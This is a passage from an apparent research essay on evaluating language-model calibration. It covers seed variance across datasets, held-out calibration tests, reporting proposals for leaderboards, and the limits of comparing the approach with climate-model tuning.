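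Versions of a model that score nearly the same on one dataset can differ widely on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the same speech recognition model six times, changing only the seed. On a held-out part of LibriSpeech, the collection of recordings used for training, the versions' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, another collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on LibriSpeech did worst. The study measured transcription errors, not calibration, so it supports the method but gives no evidence about whether errors cancel.

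Ginjala and colleagues also ran training once for each combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression. They point out that this design cannot separate an interaction from random variation. The comparison of base and post-trained models has the same limit. An interaction in one pair of models may be real for that pair, but researchers would need to repeat the training several times to attribute it to the training method.

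*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) provides a little evidence on calibration itself. It trained four models for better calibration, with three seeds each, and tested them on multiple-choice questions unlike the training data. The standard deviation of calibration error between seeds was at most 0.2 points for Vicuna-7B and OLMo-2-7B, but higher for Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B. The experiment did not select versions with equal calibration on familiar questions, so it doesn't show how often such versions differ on unfamiliar ones.

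Saving a model at several points during training is a cheaper way to get different versions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that confidence scores could become much less useful for ranking answers after one more pass through the training data. Outside researchers can use different prompts instead. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. No two formats had a correlation above 0.25. In the number format, the models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 26.8% of those when a wrong answer carried a penalty. Two formats could therefore have similar calibration scores on one test but give high confidence to different answers.

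### Keeping some calibration tests out of development

Developers could set aside some calibration tests and use them only once, after choosing the final model, prompt and any recalibration. Suppose the signed gap is zero on the tests they used to make those choices and +10 points on the ones they set aside. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the developers probably fitted their choices too closely to the old ones. If the gap appears only on questions from other sources, a distribution shift is more likely. Either result would show that the good score was not a reliable guide to calibration on new questions, though it would not prove that two errors had cancelled.

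Separating the errors matters most when models are trained to be calibrated. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) warns that adding a measure such as the Brier score to the reinforcement learning reward gives "weak and brittle learning signals" that often fail on new material. A calibration score measured on the same kind of questions used in training would not reveal this failure.

In September 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense proposed that researchers report a calibration score with every benchmark result and that major leaderboards add a column for it. Reviewers would treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like a failure to report basic training settings. They argue that this would take little extra work, because most benchmarks already include a grade for each answer and a way to obtain a confidence value. Open-ended writing is an exception, since researchers have not agreed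 on what counts as correct or how to measure confidence in a long text.

The proposal would make poor calibration harder to overlook. But it could also make cancelling errors more common, because developers would have another reason to choose model versions by their calibration score. A useful report would therefore state which calibration tests influenced training or model selection, as climate modellers recommend for their own tuning targets. It would also give the signed gap, the prompt and any temperature used for recalibration.

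Researchers can also publish their criteria in advance. Ghosh and colleagues recorded five hypotheses and the rules for judging them before they ran their main experiments. The results contradicted two, partly supported one and did not support another. They could not test the fifth, a comparison between the base and instruct models. Without the advance record, they could have left that comparison out and readers would not have known.

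### Where the comparison with climate models fails

Climate modellers have a physical theory of the parts of their models. For example, they can calculate how much sunlight a cloud should reflect and check the result against satellite measurements. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model arrives at its confidence. "Post-training overconfidence" and "hedging" are both names for changes in the same number, the model's confidence, and no independent measurement shows how large each change should be.

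The two errors may not be separate. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, in the models and task it studied, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. A model like that would have no finely graded estimate for hedging to lower, so it would not fit the description of one error followed by another.

Interventions on AI systems are also less precise than those on climate models. When climate modellers hold aerosols fixed, the equations for the rest of the climate stay the same, but a prompt against hedging is extra text that can affect everything the model does next, including its answer. The satellite data on rain were independent of the temperature record, whereas probes of this kind are trained on right and wrong answers, which calibration tests also use.

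The tests also differ in how much access to the model they require. Outside researchers rarely get the base or intermediate versions of a commercial AI model, and they can't probe its activations through a service that returns only text. They can still vary the cues for caution in a prompt and write new test questions.

AI researchers can repeat their experiments on fresh data, an advantage over fields that can test only against a single historical record, such as the 20th century. They can write thousands of new questions and assign prompts to them at random. Outside researchers could already use the released versions of Tülu 3 to compare the later stages of post-training with hedging allowed and suppressed.
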